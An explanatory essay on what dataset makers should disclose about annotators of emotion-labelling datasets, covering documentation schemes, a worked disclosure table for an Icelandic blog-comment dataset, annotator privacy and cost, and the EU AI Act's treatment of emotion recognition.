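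## What to disclose about annotators and their instructions

Few dataset makers record who labeled their data, although doing so from the start is cheap. As a result, an auditor who wants to know whose norms a classifier learned often has to pay for new labels. Existing documentation schemes cover much of what a user needs, but they mostly leave out annotators' values and politics.

### How little dataset makers report

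Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues reviewed 154 papers on emotion analysis. More than 50 introduced a dataset, but only a few mentioned collecting annotators' demographics. Most of the 154 gave no demographics for annotators or writers, though this is weaker evidence because many reused existing datasets. The review ends in 2022, so it doesn't cover any later improvement.

Biester and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for datasets in which to test for gender differences. Most of the papers they checked, which covered many language tasks, gave no annotator demographics. They emailed 23 research teams whose papers didn't make clear whether they had this information. Sixteen replied, and most of those had neither collected it nor considered doing so. Biester and colleagues therefore chose their four datasets largely by what was available. In one of the four, the dataset's creator,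 who knew all six annotators, supplied their genders instead of the annotators reporting their own.

Ohman and Koufakou (2026) write in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* that few emotion datasets used to include each annotator's individual labels, but that this is starting to change, with BRIGHTER as a recent example. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines papers from 2018 to 2025 and records how researchers recruited, trained and paid annotators, and whether the papers discuss nationality. It also distinguishes native speakers from fluent non-native speakers.

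### What the documentation schemes cover

In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* that every dataset should come with a description of its texts, writers and annotators. Surveys of two conferences had found that between 33% and 81% of papers didn't even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

Other researchers have proposed similar documents. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2021) describes two of the best known: datasheets, which list a dataset's contents and intended uses, and model cards, which describe a finished model, its intended uses and how well it performs in different settings. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) contains 25 questions for people who pay crowdworkers to label data.

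| Scheme | What it covers about annotators | Main gap for emotion labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Age, gender, ethnicity, first language, social class, relevant training | Attitudes; the original version also has no entry for instructions or the voting rule |
| Datasheets | Who helped to collect the data and how they were paid | Annotators' traits and attitudes |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Exact instructions, selection, disagreement, how individual labels became final ones | Politics, unless the dataset maker chooses to mention it |
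| Model cards | Nothing specific | Whose labels decided what counted as an error |
| Mohammad's ethics sheet for emotion recognition | Demographics, instructions, the limits of majority votes | It offers 50 considerations for developers, not a form for describing one dataset |

Data statements also cover the people who write the annotation guidelines. This is useful for emotion datasets because a guideline such as "choose neutral if you are not certain" can affect more labels than any single annotator does.

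The current version, Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024), adds the number of annotators, their proficiency in the language and the dates when they worked. If a program produced the labels, the guide recommends describing the people behind the program's training data "to the extent possible". An outsider can hardly do this for a commercial language model. Reporting the model's version and the prompt is more useful because another researcher can then at least try to repeat the labelling.

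None of the schemes lists politics as a standard entry, but Bender and Friedman include something close to it in one of their examples, a dataset of tweets that 1,065 crowdworkers and 16 experts labelled for hate speech. The dataset's creators recruited the experts for their understanding of intersectional feminism. A form with only the standard entries would describe the experts as 13 women and 3 men, aged 20 to 40 and mostly native speakers of Danish, and leave out the reason they were chosen.

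CrowdWorkSheets comes closest to filling this gap. It includes questions about which perspectives the dataset makers favoured and which they screened out. In its worked example, an imaginary team wants to keep out members of hateful online communities, so it rejects anyone who doesn't label certain tweets as toxic. This rule might also exclude people who have a narrower idea of toxicity, but users of the dataset would at least know that the team had applied it.

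Demographics can't replace this kind of information, because annotators with nearly identical profiles can label the same text very differently. Ohman and Koufakou had three women in their mid-twenties, all native English speakers and research assistants in related fields, label the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two of them marked an emotion in more than 80% of the 1,677 sentences, while the third did so in only 184 (11%). The researchers attributed the third annotator's low count to limited engagement with the task, not a different reading of the book.

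The same case shows why dataset makers should disclose how they treat blanks. The third annotator's agreement with the first was 0.08 macro-F1 when Ohman and Koufakou counted her blanks as "no emotion", and 0.39 when they compared only the sentences she had labelled.

### A disclosure list for one real dataset

*Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) describes a dataset of comments from the Icelandic blogging site blog.is. GPT-4o mini first labelled about 800,000 comments for 25 tasks, including sentiment, eight emotions and hate speech. People then labelled 12,232 of them. The table lists what a user of any such dataset should know, with the details for this one taken from the paper.

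| What to disclose | Entry for *Hotter and Colder* |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and pay | Mostly Facebook groups, with an appeal to help detect hate speech and toxic behaviour; unpaid, with a prize for one random participant |
| Number and traits | 170 people, average age 38; 49% women and 48% men; about 65% with a degree |
| Country | **Missing** |
| Languages | Icelandic instructions and comments; **first languages missing** |
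| Relevant attitudes | **Missing** |
| Choice of texts | For most tasks, mainly comments that GPT-4o mini had rated at either extreme, plus 100 random ones |
| Exact instructions | Summarised in English; **original Icelandic wording not in the paper**, though the team released its annotation software |
| Context shown | The writer's initials and inferred gender; the blog post and earlier comments on request |
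| Label set | Positive, negative or neutral; yes or no for fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, anger, contempt and indignation |
| Aggregation rule | Majority vote, with ties dropped, for comparing people with the model |
| Individual labels | 19,301 in total; **unclear whether the release shows which annotator gave each one** |
| Known group differences | **Missing** |
| Model version and prompt | GPT-4o mini, with a public prompt; **exact version missing** |

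This dataset is better documented than most, and some of the reported details partly make up for missing ones. Nobody measured the annotators' attitudes, but they volunteered after an appeal to fight toxic comments, so they probably worry about such comments more than the average Icelander does. They may therefore notice contempt or hate speech more readily.

The demographic figures may not show who supplied most of the labels. The average annotator gave 114 labels, but half of them gave 27 or fewer, so that half supplied at most about 12% of the total. If the most active annotators were mostly men in their fifties, the labels would largely reflect their readings, even though the pool is balanced by gender. Dataset makers should also report what share of the labels each group supplied.

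A purely demographic form would omit the context entry, which could matter more than the annotators' age. GPT-4o mini had predicted each writer's gender, and annotators saw the prediction beside the comment. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues told them to judge the content instead of the name. Still, an annotator who expects women to be less angry than men could read the same words differently depending on the prediction. Annotators could also turn on a feature that compared their answers with the model's. If they used it often, some of the agreement between people and GPT-4o mini could come from annotators learning to label as the model does.

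For most emotions, the aggregation rule affected few comments. Of the 547 comments that people labelled for anger, 441 (about 81%) had a label from only one person, so there was no vote on them. The dataset has a separate label for indignation, which could help distinguish moral accusation from other anger. But only 26 comments had indignation labels from at least two people, and agreement on them was low (0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa).

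The exact wording of the instructions matters too. The researchers suspect that annotators understood "sympathy" narrowly because the Icelandic word, *samúð*, is closely tied to condolences after a death. An English summary of the instructions would leave out this association. Even a detailed disclosure needs checking, since the paper gives annotator agreement on sympathy as 0.83 in the text and 0.53 in a table.

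### Privacy, pressure and cost

Disclosing demographic details can make annotators identifiable. In the Icelandic pool, about ten people had a PhD, about four gave their gender as "other", and one preferred not to state it. If the released file linked each person's labels to age, gender and education, someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might find that colleague's opinions on hate speech. Biester and colleagues accept privacy as a reasonable ground for not collecting such data.

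Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail that dataset makers can release:

1. one final label for each text;
2. the share of annotators who chose each label;
3. every annotator's labels, without names;
4. every annotator's labels, together with traits, values or relevant experience.

The fourth level is the most useful for studying groups and the most dangerous for annotators. Tech Policy Lab recommends reporting demographics only for the whole dataset, and using ranges when the group is small. This protects annotators but prevents anyone from checking whether groups labelled differently. A compromise is to publish how many people in each group chose each label for each text, such as "four of five supporters of abortion rights and two of five opponents chose anger". Users could then compare groups without following one person's labels from text to text. Researchers who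 want to study individual habits would need the full file, which the dataset maker could offer to those who agree to keep it confidential.

Another objection is that workers may feel forced to reveal their politics. Even if the question is optional, they may fear losing pay for skipping it, and that fear is realistic. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that the client rejected or didn't pay for. Dataset makers can reduce the pressure by explaining the question before people accept the job, asking it only after they have been paid, and offering "prefer not to answer". They can also ask about the issue in the texts instead of party membership. For tweets about abortion, one question about whether it should be legal would be enough. Some people will still refuse or lie, so the disclosure should include how many didn't answer.

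Cost is a weaker objection, because dataset makers already have most of the information. They wrote the instructions, chose the labels and decided how to combine them. Asking 170 annotators two questions about their attitudes would cost about $33 at the hourly rate in Niu and colleagues' study, if each annotator took a minute to answer both. Ohman and Koufakou fit the main facts about their dataset into a ten-row table.

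A strict rule could still do harm. Bender and Friedman imagine a major conference that requires complete data statements. It rejects papers by researchers from regions new to the conference because their forms are incomplete, and other researchers stop making new datasets because they can copy the statement of an old one. The incentives in this thought experiment are plausible. Accepting "unknown" as an answer would avoid much of the problem while still telling users what is missing.

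### Does disclosure change anything?

The hardest objection to answer is that people will fill in the forms and carry on as before. Mohammad warns that people who write datasheets and model cards have an incentive to make their work look good and tend to produce standard phrases without much thought. GoEmotions supports the objection, since its makers disclosed that all the annotators were Indian and researchers have gone on using the labels to study emotion in English generally.

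Prabhakaran and colleagues could test how well the majority labels in GoEmotions represented individual annotators only because the dataset's creators had released each annotator's labels. Without such releases, critics of a dataset have to guess or pay for new labels.

Ordinary users are unlikely to read a dataset's documentation, so the most important facts should appear next to the result. A chart based on GoEmotions could carry the note "The labels behind this chart came from 82 English speakers in India who did not see the surrounding conversations." Editors could refuse charts without such a note, and public agencies could refuse to buy a classifier if the seller leaves the list blank. These rules would give dataset makers a reason to fill it in properly.

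Mohammad also recommends explaining that there is no single correct emotion label and that labels depend on who gave them, when, and under what instructions. A disclosure that lists the annotators but calls their majority vote "the true emotion" would still encourage readers to believe that only one label is correct.

### What the law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition, but they don't cover ordinary text classifiers. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as a face or voice. The text of a post isn't biometric data, although the way a person types can be.

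The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, and give sentiment analysis of an article's tone as an example outside it. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and the ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could read it as covering an employer who scans staff messages for anger.

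A text classifier can still fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems because of how it is used. For example, the rules can cover a program that scores job applicants' letters for enthusiasm, since recruitment is one of the listed uses. Developers of high-risk systems must manage how they label and combine training data, state what the data are supposed to measure, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and describe the labelling procedure in the technical documentation. But the Act doesn't specifically require them to record annotators' traits or politics, and the documentation is for regulators, not the public.

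The EU planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A newspaper's chart of anger about abortion would normally still fall outside the high-risk rules after those dates, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

European data protection law affects what dataset makers can ask annotators. It gives special protection to political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin, so a team that records these details about identifiable annotators needs the annotators' explicit consent or another legal ground, such as the exception for research. Consent may not be valid if the annotators are the team's employees, because they may not feel free to refuse. For most studies of public debate, the law therefore limits questions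 about annotators' politics more than it requires them.
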